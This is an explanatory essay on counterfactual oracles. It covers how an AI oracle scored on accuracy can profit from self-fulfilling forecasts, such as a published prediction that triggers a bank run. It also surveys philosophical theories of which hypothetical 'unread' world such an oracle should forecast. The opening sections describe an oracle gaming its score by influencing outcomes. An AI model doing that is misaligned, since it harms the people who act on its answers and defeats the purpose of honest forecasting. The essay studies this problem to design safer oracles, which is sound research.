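# Choosing the hypothetical world in which an AI's answer goes unread

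## Why an oracle reasons about a world in which its answer goes unread

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action. Its appeal is that it cannot move money or run machinery, so it can affect the world only through the text of its answers. Researchers still take the idea seriously. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and leaves any acting to separate code that people can audit.

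Even an oracle that can affect the world only through its answers can cause trouble, because people act on what they read. Rubi and Johannes (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would have been correct, so the facts alone don't determine which one the oracle gives.

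A common remedy is to have the oracle forecast an unread world, one in which nobody reads its answer before events settle the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked out one such design, the counterfactual oracle, in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if something false were true. But an answer can go unread for many reasons, and they do not all lead to the same forecast. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over the closely related question of how much of the world to change when supposing that one event had gone differently.

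### A bank, a forecast and a run

Suppose a finance ministry asks an oracle on Monday whether a certain bank will fail by Friday, and publishes whatever it answers. In this illustration, the bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody sees the answer. A published "yes" starts a run and raises the chance to 95%, while a published "no" calms a few depositors and lowers it to 15%.

If the oracle is scored on whether its answer comes true, its best answer is "yes", which would be right 95% of the time, compared with 85% for "no". Answering "yes" probably ruins a bank that would otherwise have had an 80% chance of surviving. The oracle doesn't have to want the bank to fail for this to happen, because the score depends only on whether the answer matches the outcome.

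Asking for a probability does not remove the problem. Designers would normally score a probability with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what it believes. Under one such rule, the penalty is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with failure counted as 1 and survival as 0. Suppose that publishing 95% produces a 95% chance of failure, and publishing 15% produces a 15% chance. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected penalty is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, for the first and 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.13, for the second. The oracle therefore expects a better score from publishing 95%, the forecast that causes the run.

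Proper scoring rules guarantee that an honest forecast gets the best expected score, assuming the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption and prove that the best-scoring report then generally differs from the forecaster's own belief. In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted. Such forecasts are called fixed points.

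It is unclear whether a real system would learn to exploit this. Rubi and Johannes point out that an oracle that learns from historical data never sees a case in which its own prediction changed the result. The data therefore fit an oracle that ignores its influence just as well as one that uses it.

A published warning can start a bank run. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to bank regulators that heavy withdrawals could leave IndyMac, a California savings bank, in a "disastrous financial situation" (KPBS, 2008). The letter became public, and depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days (Office of Thrift Supervision, *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC*, 2008). The Office, IndyMac's federal regulator, closed the bank on July 11 and named the run as the immediate cause.

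In *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB*, the Treasury Office of Inspector General (2009) found that the run contributed to the timing of the failure, but that the underlying cause was the unsafe way IndyMac had operated. The same review faulted the regulator's supervision, which gave the regulator some reason to stress the letter instead. The two accounts differ partly over how long IndyMac would have lasted if nobody had read the letter, which nobody could observe.

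The ministry's oracle has no reward for starting a bank run if it reasons about a world in which its answer goes unread. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the standard question-answering system as having both the incentive and the ability to influence the world. In the unread world, the oracle lacks that ability because no depositor sees its answer. The chance of failure is 20% whatever the oracle writes, so 20% is the one best forecast.

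The drawback is that the forecast describes a week in which nobody reads it, which is not the week the ministry will have if it reads the forecast. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using feedback only from cases in which nobody saw the prediction. When people did see it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the predicted figure, so a company on course for a profit of 6, with a forecast of 6, ended up with 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in the unread cases but stayed well above zero in the read ones.

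Sometimes that gap is welcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants warnings that turn out wrong because people act on them. A ministry that learns of a 20% risk can arrange a loan for the bank, and it would be a good result if the risk then dropped to 5%.

### Five ways for an answer to go unread

"Nobody reads the answer" leaves open why nobody reads it. The table gives five histories that fit the description, again with illustrative figures.

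| How the answer goes unread | What else differs from the actual week | Chance that the bank fails |
|---|---|---|
| A bit on the screen flips against the laws of physics and garbles the answer | Nothing before that instant | 20% |
| A fire alarm calls the analyst away until after Friday's deadline | Whatever set off the alarm | 30% |
| A random switch deletes the answer | Only how the switch comes out | 20%, if nobody asks again |
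| Nobody can ever read any oracle's answer | Years of banking supervision without usable oracles | 10% |
| No oracle exists | People look for a substitute | 50% |

The flipped bit changes the least. The world runs exactly as it did until Monday noon, when one thing goes wrong on a screen, and the staff carry on with their week. But it does require a miracle, which in this literature means only an event that breaks one of the actual world's laws of nature.

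The fire alarm breaks no laws. It is a mundane path, meaning an ordinary chain of events that leads to the assumed situation. But the causes of an alarm may be connected to the bank. In this ministry they are, which is where the 30% comes from (the arithmetic is below).

With the random switch, the oracle's forecast depends largely on what the staff do after its answer is deleted. The deletion is an erasure event, a random event built into the oracle's set-up that hides the answer from all readers. If the staff do nothing, the forecast is 20%. If they put the same question to a second oracle and publish its reply, people will again read a forecast about the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this, because the first oracle might anticipate the second one's answer and build it into its own forecast.

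A world with no oracle at all is complicated because, as Rubi and Johannes note, people in it would have an incentive to build an oracle and question it. By Friday the ministry would more likely hire a forecasting firm than build an oracle, and depositors would run if the firm's worries leaked, which is the reason for the 50%. A commenter on their essay proposed the alternative in the table's fourth row, where something like a law of nature prevents anyone from reading an oracle's predictions. Nobody in that world would bother to build a second oracle, because it would be as useless as the first.

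That assumption stops people from looking for another oracle, but it also changes events far in the past. A ministry that had never had a usable oracle might have kept a larger staff of bank inspectors, who might have dealt with this bank's problems in the spring. The answer for that world is 10%, which is of very little use to the actual ministry, because it has no such inspectors. Rubi and Johannes make the same complaint about assuming that oracles are impossible to build. They argue that the resulting world differs so much from the real one that forecasts about it are no longer useful for some purposes.

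So the same question, asked on the same Monday, has answers ranging from 10% to 50%. The ministry might do nothing at 10%, but it would be preparing to take over the bank at 50%.

### What to hold fixed

Philosophers discuss such cases in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete history of how things could have gone, and the actual world is one of them. To evaluate a counterfactual, one looks at worlds in which its "if" part, the antecedent, is true and checks what else happens there. The antecedent "nobody read the answer" is true in a vast number of worlds, including all five in the table, so a theory of counterfactuals needs a rule for choosing which of them to consider.

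Ordinary speech settles this by context, and different contexts can give opposite answers. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, uses a standard example. You are standing on a tall building with no safety net below. A friend says that if you jumped, you would die. You reply that you have no death wish, so if you jumped, there would be a net. Both remarks sound fine, yet they cannot both be true on a single reading. Your friend holds the missing net fixed, while you hold your wish to live fixed and infer that a net would already have been there. Reasoning from a changed event to changes in what came before it is called backtracking.

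The ministry's question can also be read in both ways. In the first, the oracle keeps the bank's condition as it is and supposes only that nobody reads the answer. In the second, it asks what would have to be happening that week for an answer to go unread, and revises its view of the bank to match.

Statisticians draw the contrast more precisely, as one between conditioning and intervention. Conditioning means treating the assumed event as evidence and updating beliefs about everything, including the event's causes. Intervention means setting a variable by hand in a causal model (a description of which things influence which) and cutting the variable off from its usual causes.

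Suppose one week in four is tense, with several banks short of cash, and the oracle cannot tell which weeks these are. When nobody reads its answer, the bank fails in 50% of tense weeks and 10% of calm ones. Over 400 weeks in which the answer goes unread, the bank fails in 50 of the 100 tense weeks and 30 of the 300 calm ones. That is 80 failures in all, which matches the 20% from before.

Now add the alarm. In tense weeks the ministry is full day and night, and the fire alarm rings on 30% of Mondays. In calm weeks it rings on 10%. That gives 30 alarms in tense weeks and 30 in calm weeks. An oracle that conditions on the alarm considers only those 60 Mondays, half of them in tense weeks, and expects 15 + 3 = 18 failures:

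P(failure | alarm) = 18/60 = 30%

An oracle that intervenes makes the alarm ring on all 400 Mondays and leaves the mix of tense and calm weeks as it was:

P(failure | do(alarm = on)) = 80/400 = 20%

The alarm doesn't harm the bank in either calculation. It is a symptom of a tense week, and only conditioning treats it as evidence of one. If the oracle already knew that the week was tense, both methods would give 50%, because the alarm would add no information.

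The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard theory of such models. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) summarises his three levels of question: what one would observe, what would follow from an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular episode if something in it had been different. Pearl's method for answering the third is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, replace the event in question, and run the same mechanisms forward.

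### Either the laws or the past

An intervention stipulates an event without explaining how it could have come about. Trying to explain this leads to a dilemma, which Dorr (2016) introduces in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* with the example of a blink. If you had blinked once more than you did while reading the last sentence, it seems obvious that the distant past and the laws of nature would both have been the same. But according to determinism, the state of the world in the distant past and the laws together fix everything that happens afterwards, so the extra blink would have required at least one of them to be different.

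The same goes for the ministry. If determinism is true, the complete state of the world a thousand years ago and the laws of nature together entail that the analyst reads the answer on Monday. If that state and those laws would still have held had she not read it, then everything they jointly entail would also have been true. So if she had not read the answer, she would have read it.

Dorr lists four possible responses. One is to accept the absurd result and say that in a deterministic world nothing would have been different, whatever one supposes. Another, which Gallow adopts, is to reject the step that combines the two assumptions, so that each would have held on its own but their joint consequences would not. Standard theories adopt one of the other two, which are to give up the laws or to give up the past. Both are uncomfortable, because giving up the laws suggests that our best physics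 would have been false if an analyst had looked away from a screen, and giving up the past suggests that the early universe would have been different.

Determinism may be false. If physics contains real chance, a switch driven by that chance could have come out the other way with the same past and no broken law, which is one attraction of random deletion. This doesn't apply to a switch driven by an ordinary computer's random-number program. Dorr also notes that many physicists and philosophers of physics take determinism quite seriously.

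There are five main views on which world the oracle should forecast. The philosopher David Lewis's theory keeps the past as it was until shortly before the event, then allows a small violation of the laws of nature. Dorr keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ all the way back. Causal modellers intervene in a model to make the answer unread, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) does with a diagram of two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they do not. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a device that occasionally hides the answer, and reward the oracle only when it does. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) rejects the unread world, arguing that whoever asks a question will read the answer. He has the oracle forecast what happens once they do.

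Systems that act also have to choose a hypothetical world. A trading program that compares selling with holding has to work out what would happen if it sold. If it is in fact going to hold, it needs some hypothetical world in which it sells. The choice of world can cost money. Gallow describes a bettor who is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens. Causal decision theory ranks her options by the results they would bring about. If the theory assumes that choosing otherwise would have taken a miracle, it recommends a bet that she is sure will pay $1 over one that she is sure would pay $10.

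## Keep the past and allow a small violation of natural law

In 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman tried to work out which facts to hold fixed when evaluating a counterfactual. It seems true that a certain dry match would have lit if someone had struck it. Striking alone does not guarantee a flame, so Goodman treated the claim as an argument that also relies on background facts, such as the dryness of the match and the oxygen around it. But another fact is that the match did not light. If we hold that fact and the oxygen fixed and suppose that someone struck the match, we can conclude that it would have been wet. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still have held if someone had struck the match, but that condition is itself a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn, 2020) quotes his admission that he saw no way out of this circle.

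Robert Stalnaker's solution, in 1968, was to compare whole worlds. On his theory, a counterfactual is true if its consequent, the "then" part, holds in the world where the antecedent is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. David Lewis published a very similar theory in 1973, but doubted that there is always exactly one such closest world. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and neither world seems closer to ours. Lewis allowed such ties. On his theory, a counterfactual is true when its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where the antecedent holds, so it is not true that the two would both have been French, or that they would both have been Italian.

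Hájek (2025) says in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that philosophers agree unusually widely on this approach, but argues that they are wrong. An oracle built on this approach would forecast the closest world in which nobody reads its answer, so its designers would need to know what makes one world closer than another.

### Nixon and the button

Lewis at first relied on everyday judgements of overall similarity. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett 1984) describes a counterexample that Bennett and Kit Fine had found independently. Suppose that in 1972 President Nixon had a button that would have launched a nuclear war, but never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a war. But a world with a nuclear war is very different from ours, and a world where he presses the button, the current fails in the wire and no war follows is far more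 similar. If closeness is everyday similarity, the peaceful world is closer and the counterfactual is false.

An oracle that measured closeness this way would be useless to the ministry. Suppose its published forecast starts a run and the bank fails. Among worlds where nobody reads the forecast, the ones most like the actual week are those where the bank fails anyway. The forecast for the unread world would then depend on what readers did in the real one, which is the influence the designers wanted to remove.

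Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that offhand resemblance was the wrong standard. He put the considerations that matter in order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and varied violations of natural law.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in things people care about greatly.

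Lewis assumed determinism for this purpose. Four kinds of world then compete to be the closest one in which Nixon presses the button.

| Candidate world | Violations of law | Exact match with actual history |
|---|---|---|
| Late small miracle: a few neurons misfire, Nixon presses, war follows | One small | Everything until just before the press |
| Different past: Nixon presses for ordinary reasons, war follows | None | Nothing |
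| Partial cover-up: neurons misfire, Nixon presses, the current dies in the wire | Two small | Everything until just before the press |
| Full reconvergence: Nixon presses, and a miracle removes every effect | At least one large | Everything except a few seconds |

The world with a different past breaks no laws, but if determinism is true, it never exactly matches the actual world, so it does worse on the second priority.

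The partial cover-up stops the war without restoring the actual course of events. Bennett lists what it leaves behind: heat in the wire, specks of dust out of place, light from Nixon's thumb already halfway to the moon. The exact match therefore ends at the same moment as in the first world, and the extra miracle in the wire counts against the cover-up under the third priority. The cover-up world does look more like ours, but that resemblance falls under the fourth priority. Lewis also argued that the resemblance would not last, because small differences grow. One of the specks gets into someone's eye, and within a thousand or a million years the peaceful world is as different from ours as the ruined one.

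Full reconvergence would have to restore everything, including the light, and that would take many different violations at once, which the first priority rules out. The world with the late small miracle therefore ranks closest, which supports the judgement that there would have been a war.

Bennett called the result brilliant but doubted that the ranking needed all its parts. It would take a miracle for the current to die out in the wire, so a theory that banned every miracle, as Dorr's does, would also give the right answer about Nixon.

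### The analyst is still waiting

By Lewis's ranking, the closest world in which the ministry doesn't read the answer is the one with the flipped bit. It matches the actual week until an instant before noon on Monday, when the analyst's screen goes blank.

This design has important advantages. The oracle knows a great deal about the bank's deposits and loans up to Monday morning, and can use all of it. It also doesn't have to invent a reason why the answer went unread. A miraculous flipped bit has no cause, so unlike the fire alarm, it provides no evidence about the bank.

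Holding the past fixed also settles arguments like this one, which Lewis adapted from P. B. Downing and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz quotes in his post *A fork time puzzle*. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis's ranking keeps the quarrel, so Jack would refuse. Bennett, who had once used this kind of story, later decided that it proved little. The first half of the argument keeps Jack's anger and ignores Jim's pride, while the second half does the reverse, and any consistent choice of facts would avoid the contradiction. That seems right, but a programmer still has to make a consistent choice, and "keep the past" is an easy one to state.

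The trouble is that the past includes the analyst's expectations. She has sat down to read a forecast, and the screen is blank. The earlier figure of 20% for a flipped bit took it for granted that the staff carry on with their week. Suppose instead that half the time she reports the fault, rumours spread that the ministry can't get an answer about this particular bank, and the bank's chance of failing rises to 40%. The forecast becomes

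0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 40% = 30%

If we move the divergence back to nine o'clock, a small miracle in her manager's brain leads him to give her a different job for the week. The answer arrives on a screen nobody is watching, nobody misses it, and the forecast is 20%.

Bennett discussed this problem later in *A Philosophical Guide to Conditionals* (2003). He called the divergence a fork, and the run-up from it to the antecedent a ramp. One of his examples concerns what would have happened if the German army had reached Moscow on 15 August 1941. Schwarz, in *Unspecific antecedents*, explains why the divergence can't come too late. The Germans were far from Moscow that morning, though under quantum mechanics there was a minuscule chance that they would suddenly turn up on its outskirts. If they had, they would have met few defenders and wondered how they had got there. Anyone who asks about a German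 advance on Moscow instead has in mind a world that diverges earlier, so that the army can travel by road.

Lewis's ranking favors both small miracles and a long exact match with actual history. Bennett points out that these can conflict, because an earlier miracle can often be smaller, while a later one preserves more of actual history. Just before noon, a miracle that changes a single bit is enough, but once light from the text is on its way to the analyst's eyes, stopping it would take many violations of natural law. Among small miracles, the ranking puts the extent of exact match first, so the latest one ranks highest. This gives the ministry the world with the puzzled analyst and a forecast of 30%.

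A programmer could override the ranking and require a longer run-up, but that would allow backtracking. In *A fork time puzzle*, Schwarz imagines a world that diverges from ours shortly before Jim and Jack's quarrel, by whatever small change lets Jim ask for help the next day. Since Jim is proud, the easiest change is one that prevents the quarrel. Similarly, if the ministry's hypothetical world diverges a week before the forecast, the easiest change that leads a diligent analyst to ignore a report on a bank may be one that removes the bank's problems. Perhaps the bank finds a large new depositor that week, and its chance of failing drops to, say, 8%. The ministry then gets a forecast for a healthier bank than the real one.

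### An egg with a false history

None of Lewis's four priorities mentions the past or the future. He did not want to rule out backward causation by definition, so he needed a feature of the world that would make his ranking keep the past and let the future vary. He chose a difference in the size of miracles. A world can depart from the actual course of history through one small miracle, but it needs a large one to rejoin that course, because events leave so many traces.

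Elga (2001), in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that this is false in many everyday cases. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. A world where she never cracks the egg, but which matches ours exactly from 8:05 on, would still contain a fried egg, her memory of cracking it, and even a neighbour's videotape of her doing so. Lewis would expect faking all this at 8:05 to take a huge miracle, but Elga does it by moving a few molecules in the pan.

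He takes the state of the world at 8:05, makes that small change, and runs the laws backwards. Without the change, this gives actual history in reverse. The egg uncooks, vibrations in the pan and waves in the air converge on it, and together they throw it up into its shell. The laws of mechanics allow this, but it depends on extremely precise coordination among a vast number of molecules.

Elga shows how fragile the coordination is by using phase space, the set of all possible states of a system, where each point gives the position and momentum of every particle. Many points correspond to a cooked egg that looks just like Gretta's. Only a tiny proportion of them lead, when run backward in time, to an egg that jumps back into its shell, and these are scattered in specks and thin strands. Almost every point near them therefore leads back to an ordinary egg that stays in the pan. Elga concludes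 that some of these nearby points differ from the actual state in only a few molecules. The displaced molecules knock into others, the disturbance spreads, and the converging waves never form.

In the altered world, as time runs backwards, the egg stays in the pan, cools and rots. In normal time order, a puddle of rotten slime forms in the pan, gradually becomes fresh, warms up, and by 8:05 looks like an egg that someone has just fried. Gretta's memory and the neighbour's tape form in equally strange ways. All the traces are misleading, and the whole history contains one small violation of natural law, at 8:05.

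This world matches our entire future after 8:05, much as a world with an early miracle matches our past. Lewis's ranking gives no clear reason to prefer the world with the early miracle.

That would be serious for an oracle. Suppose the analyst reads nothing at noon, and a small miracle at 12:05 returns the world to its actual course. From then on she seems to remember reading the forecast, the press office has a copy, and depositors are queuing outside the bank. An oracle that forecast this world would be forecasting the bank run that its own answer caused. Changing the antecedent to "nobody reads the answer all week" would rule out this world, but the miracle could come just after Friday's deadline instead. Every record of the week would then match the actual records, including any the ministry used to score the forecast.

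One possible reply is to count bizarre coincidences against a world even when they break no law. In 1986 Lewis introduced the quasi-miracle, a lawful but remarkable coincidence in which chance events seem coordinated. He was worried about worlds with real chance, where luck could erase every effect of Nixon pressing the button. Slime that turns into a fried egg also seems to qualify. Hájek objects that what seems remarkable depends on the observer, and that Lewis never explained how to weigh a quasi-miracle against a real miracle or a loss of exact match.

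J. Robert G. Williams tried to make the idea more objective by replacing "remarkable" with a mathematical definition of non-randomness, so that worlds with non-random patterns of chance outcomes are further away. Hájek objects by dividing the universe into a huge number of small regions. On Williams's account, if you had blinked just now, nothing atypical would have happened in the first region, or in the second, and so on. Together these claims imply that nothing atypical would have happened anywhere, which is hard to believe of a whole universe. Coins raise a similar problem. If 20 heads in a row is a quasi-miracle and 19 is not, then a coin that had landed heads 19 times would have landed tails on the next toss, which is the gambler's fallacy.

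A programmer can more simply write the direction of time into the rule, by requiring a match with the past up to the divergence and giving no credit for matching the future. This follows what Schwarz describes as the usual way of evaluating counterfactuals, "Rewind, Revise, Re-Run". Such a rule doesn't explain why the future depends on the past and not the reverse, as Lewis hoped to do, but forecasting a bank failure doesn't require that explanation. Elga's argument is therefore much more damaging to Lewis's philosophical project than to an oracle that uses this rule.

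### Similar worlds and probable worlds

Hájek has two complaints about the phrase "most similar worlds", and the first is about "most". Any theory that considers only the top-ranked worlds ignores all the others, however it ranks them. If a fair coin stayed in someone's pocket, the claim that it would have landed heads if tossed isn't true. But such a theory makes the claim true if even one world where the coin lands heads ranks above every world where it lands tails. Hájek also asks people about the sentence "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". Nearly everyone calls it false, but the theory makes it true if Rome is easier to get to.

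The antecedent "nobody reads the answer" is just as broad, because it covers both flipped bits and fire alarms. A ministry that hears "if nobody reads the answer, the bank will probably survive" could reasonably apply this to both cases, although the oracle's prediction was computed only for flipped bits.

One reply to the Rome example uses the sentence "If Spain had fought for the Allies or the Axis in the Second World War, it would have fought for the Axis." People accept this sentence, but they don't infer that if Spain had fought for the Allies, it would have fought for the Axis. Schwarz therefore thinks that the broader reading comes from how people use such sentences in conversation, not from their literal meaning. Even if he is right, the ministry still has to find out which cases the forecast covers.

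Hájek's other complaint, about "similar", is harder to answer, because the most similar world can be the least probable one. Suppose an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, did not decay last year. If it had decayed during the year, the last second would have been the least likely time, because earlier times are more likely than later ones. But a decay in the last second leaves the most history unchanged, so by Lewis's ranking that is when it would have happened. By the same reasoning, if anyone who didn't click their fingers last year had done so, they would have clicked them at the very end of New Year's Eve.

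This also matters for practical questions. Suppose the bank fails late on Friday, and the ministry asks whether a loan at some point in the week would have saved it. Lewis's ranking places the loan at the last possible moment on Friday, when it might be too late to help, even though a loan on Monday might have worked.

Starting the divergence before the whole period, as Bennett suggested, removes the bias towards late events but causes a logical problem, which *A fork time puzzle* describes. If an early loan would have saved the bank, a late loan would have saved it, and those are the only possibilities, then surely a loan would have saved it. But when each claim about a loan has its own divergence time, the conclusion no longer follows, because it may depend on different worlds from the other two claims. Schwarz ends the post unsure what to think.

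Hájek would drop similarity and use chance. On his account, a counterfactual is true if the chance of the consequent given the antecedent was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before the antecedent. This has the odd result that "if the cup had been released, it would have fallen" is false, since there was a slight chance that a gust would lift it. Hájek accepts that most everyday counterfactuals are false, though many are close to true. For an oracle this costs little, because the same approach also covers chances below 1:

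forecast = chance, at time t, that the bank fails given that nobody reads the answer

Schwarz argues that this is still a kind of similarity theory, one that puts worlds that obey the laws of chance first, then sorts them by how late they diverge from ours. Hájek finds that description strained, since the theory relies entirely on the chances. Under either description, someone has to choose t. If t is a moment before noon, the analyst is still looking at a blank screen.

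### What the programmer would have to supply

An instruction to forecast the closest unread world doesn't specify how to get a percentage. Under determinism, the bank either fails in a given world or doesn't, so no single world contains a 20% chance of failure. The percentage has to come from the oracle's uncertainty about which world is actual. For each world it considers possible, the oracle would find the closest unread world, check whether the bank fails there, and weight the result by the probability of the world it started from. If the staff carry on as normal, this gives the same 20% as the earlier count of tense and calm weeks.

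If several unread worlds are equally close, as with Bizet and Verdi, the oracle also needs a rule for dividing the weight among them.

What counts as a small miracle depends on what the oracle's model contains. A working oracle would not simulate the particles in a computer screen. Its model might contain deposits, withdrawals, news reports and ministry decisions. A blank screen is a minor change if the model includes screens. Otherwise, the smallest available change might be that the ministry ignores its oracle, which would itself be news and could frighten depositors.

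Above all, the programmer needs a measure of the distance between worlds. So does any "closest world" rule for AI, including the one Stuart Armstrong has proposed. A crude measure for the ministry could add one point for each hour before noon that doesn't exactly match actual history, and w points for leaving the staff in a situation that makes no sense to them. The flipped bit changes almost no history but baffles the analyst, so its distance is w. The manager's change of plan at nine o'clock changes three hours, so its distance is 3. If the programmer sets w at 2, the flipped bit is closer and the forecast is 30%. If w is 4, the change of plan is closer and the forecast is 20%. Lewis's ranking in effect sets w at zero, and the programmer can't tell from the bank's accounts whether to do the same.

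## Keep the laws and let the past differ

Lewis allows a small miracle, while Dorr keeps the laws and lets the past differ all the way back. Dorr argues that this is no worse than a miracle affecting one bit on a screen, because miracles have stranger consequences than they seem to, and because the changes to the past can be too small for anyone to notice.

### Frank's glass of water

In Dorr's main example, a philosopher of physics called Frank has spent his career defending a simple deterministic law, L, which is in fact true. He is debating Nancy, who wrongly thinks that L has isolated exceptions. There is no glass of water on Frank's lectern. Suppose someone had put one there:

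1. L and the exact state of the distant past together entail that there is no glass.
2. On Lewis's view, the distant past would have been exactly the same if there had been a glass.
3. L would therefore have been false.
4. So if someone had given Frank a glass of water, he would have devoted his whole career to a mistake.

The same reasoning implies that anyone who had told Frank his career was a mistake would have been right. Lewis can say that the violation would have been tiny, but Frank defended the claim that L holds without exception.

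An oracle could have the same problem. Suppose a physicist asks it whether L has any exceptions, and it answers for the world with the flipped bit. That world contains an exception on the physicist's screen, so the correct answer there is "yes".

Dorr also checks whether the argument works against his own view. For that, someone would need to have staked a career on a claim about the early universe that, given the laws, rules out a glass of water on one lectern billions of years later. Such a claim would have to describe a vast number of particles to so many decimal places that nobody could state it. His closest example is Lavinia, who has devoted her career to the claim that the early universe, whatever it was like, guaranteed that her lectern would have no glass on it during a certain debate. A glass would have proved her wrong, but that hardly seems strange given what she chose to work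 on. Oracles are in a similar position, since people ask them about the laws of nature, but nobody asks for the complete microscopic state of the early universe.

Believing in counterfactual miracles would also distort how Frank feels and acts. Whatever foolish thing he does, he can tell himself that L would have been false and his career wasted if he had acted differently, so he never has reason to regret it. Suppose he buys ten lottery tickets every time he leaves the house. He expects to buy them again, so he thinks L would be false if he didn't, and causal decision theory recommends buying them. Nancy is even worse off if Frank convinces her that L is true. She wishes it were false, so the theory recommends whatever she thinks she is least likely to do, and as soon as she leans towards one option, another looks better.

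### How much of the past has to change

Lewis avoided this route because he doubted that a lawful world where Nixon presses the button could stay close to ours for long beforehand, since small differences grow. This matters because everyday counterfactuals rely on history. For example, "If John had forgotten breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months" is true only if the previous months stay roughly as they were.

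Dorr replies that a nearly identical past is enough, and that physics allows one. In our best deterministic theories, two worlds that start close enough together stay as close as you like for any finite time you choose. The growth of small differences helps his case, because it allows two worlds that are indistinguishable at noon to be plainly different seconds later. For example, if a difference grows tenfold every second, a gap of a trillionth of a metre at noon was a trillionth of a trillionth of a metre 12 seconds earlier and will be a full metre 12 seconds later.

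So the lawful worlds that stay very close to ours until a given moment should have many different continuations. Whenever someone spins a roulette wheel, Dorr expects that, for each number, the ball lands on it in some of these worlds. The worlds should also include any medically possible pattern of firing in a person's brain over the next few seconds, which is enough for an extra blink, or for an analyst to look out of the window. This depends on a conjecture from statistical mechanics that once you know the large-scale state of the world now, learning its large-scale past gives you almost no further information about its large-scale future. He doesn't expect a proof soon, even for a toy system, but physicists use assumptions like this to derive equations that have proved extremely accurate.

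Some antecedents need a much earlier change. Suppose a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, when the president and everyone in the line of succession were there. It seems the United States would have had no president left. But every big comet is so far away that one would have had to change course weeks or years ago, and astronomers would have had time to warn the city. Dorr leaves open whether we should accept that there would still have been a president, or hold fixed only the history of the Earth and let freak events hide the comet from every telescope.

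Worlds in which the answer goes unread also vary in how long they must visibly diverge from actual history. If an analyst is distracted and misses the answer, the divergence can last a few seconds, while a world where nobody has ever read an oracle's answer must diverge for years, and only freak events could keep the rest of its banking history the same as ours.

### Whether the present would change the past

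On this view, the early universe would have been microscopically different if the analyst had looked out of the window. One objection is that looking out of the window would then affect the early universe, which is absurd.

Dorr answers that one event can depend counterfactually on another without being its effect, and that Lewis needs this answer too. Suppose a bomb explodes and brings down a flimsy building. A small miracle just before the blast would prevent both events. Saving the building despite the explosion would require an earlier miracle, so that someone moved the bomb or shored up the walls. Lewis prefers the latest small miracle, so on his theory the bomb would not have exploded if the building had not collapsed, but nobody concludes that the collapse caused the explosion.

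The objection matters even less for an oracle. Its data describe the bank's deposits, loans and press coverage, not the positions of molecules, and everything in those data about the past remains true in the hypothetical world. For most forecasts, then, it makes almost no difference whether that world contains a tiny miracle or a microscopically different past. How the analyst comes to miss the answer does change the forecast.

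### The fire alarm rings

Strange events can still happen when miracles are banned. A stray cosmic ray could garble the answer on the screen without breaking the laws, and the analyst would be as puzzled as she was by the miraculous bit, so the forecast would again be 30%.

Dorr prefers to suppose a less dramatic past, much as Bennett's German army needed time to reach Moscow by road. Suppose Fred tells Mary on the phone that he would hug her if he were there. A freak gust of air could carry him to her without breaking any laws of nature, but he would not feel like hugging her when he arrived. It makes more sense to suppose that he travelled in the usual way.

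The fire alarm is a mundane path of this kind. The oracle that treated the alarm as evidence of a tense week also arrived at 30%, but Dorr's view doesn't require that inference. By Monday morning it is already a large-scale fact whether several banks are short of cash, so the oracle can hold it fixed and change only the last few minutes, in which some dust drifts into a smoke detector. If the alarm does nothing else, the forecast is 20%. (If the world diverged before the banks ran short, the oracle might have to revise that fact too.)

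But alarms have effects of their own. Suppose that after one alarm in five, someone films officials hurrying out of the finance ministry, and the video starts a rumour that raises the bank's chance of failing to 60%. The forecast is then

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%

The extra 8 points have nothing to do with the bank's condition or the oracle's answer. A long phone call from her sister would also keep the analyst away from the screen, without adding to the risk. Both paths obey the laws and leave the earlier past nearly unchanged, so a ban on miracles rules out neither. The oracle could weight them by likelihood. If such calls are nine times as common as alarms, the forecast is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 28% = 20.8%.

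### If the laws involve chance

If the laws are indeterministic, the analyst could have looked away without a different past or a broken law, just as a switch driven by real chance could have deleted the answer. Schwarz assumes indeterminism to avoid choosing between Lewis and Dorr.

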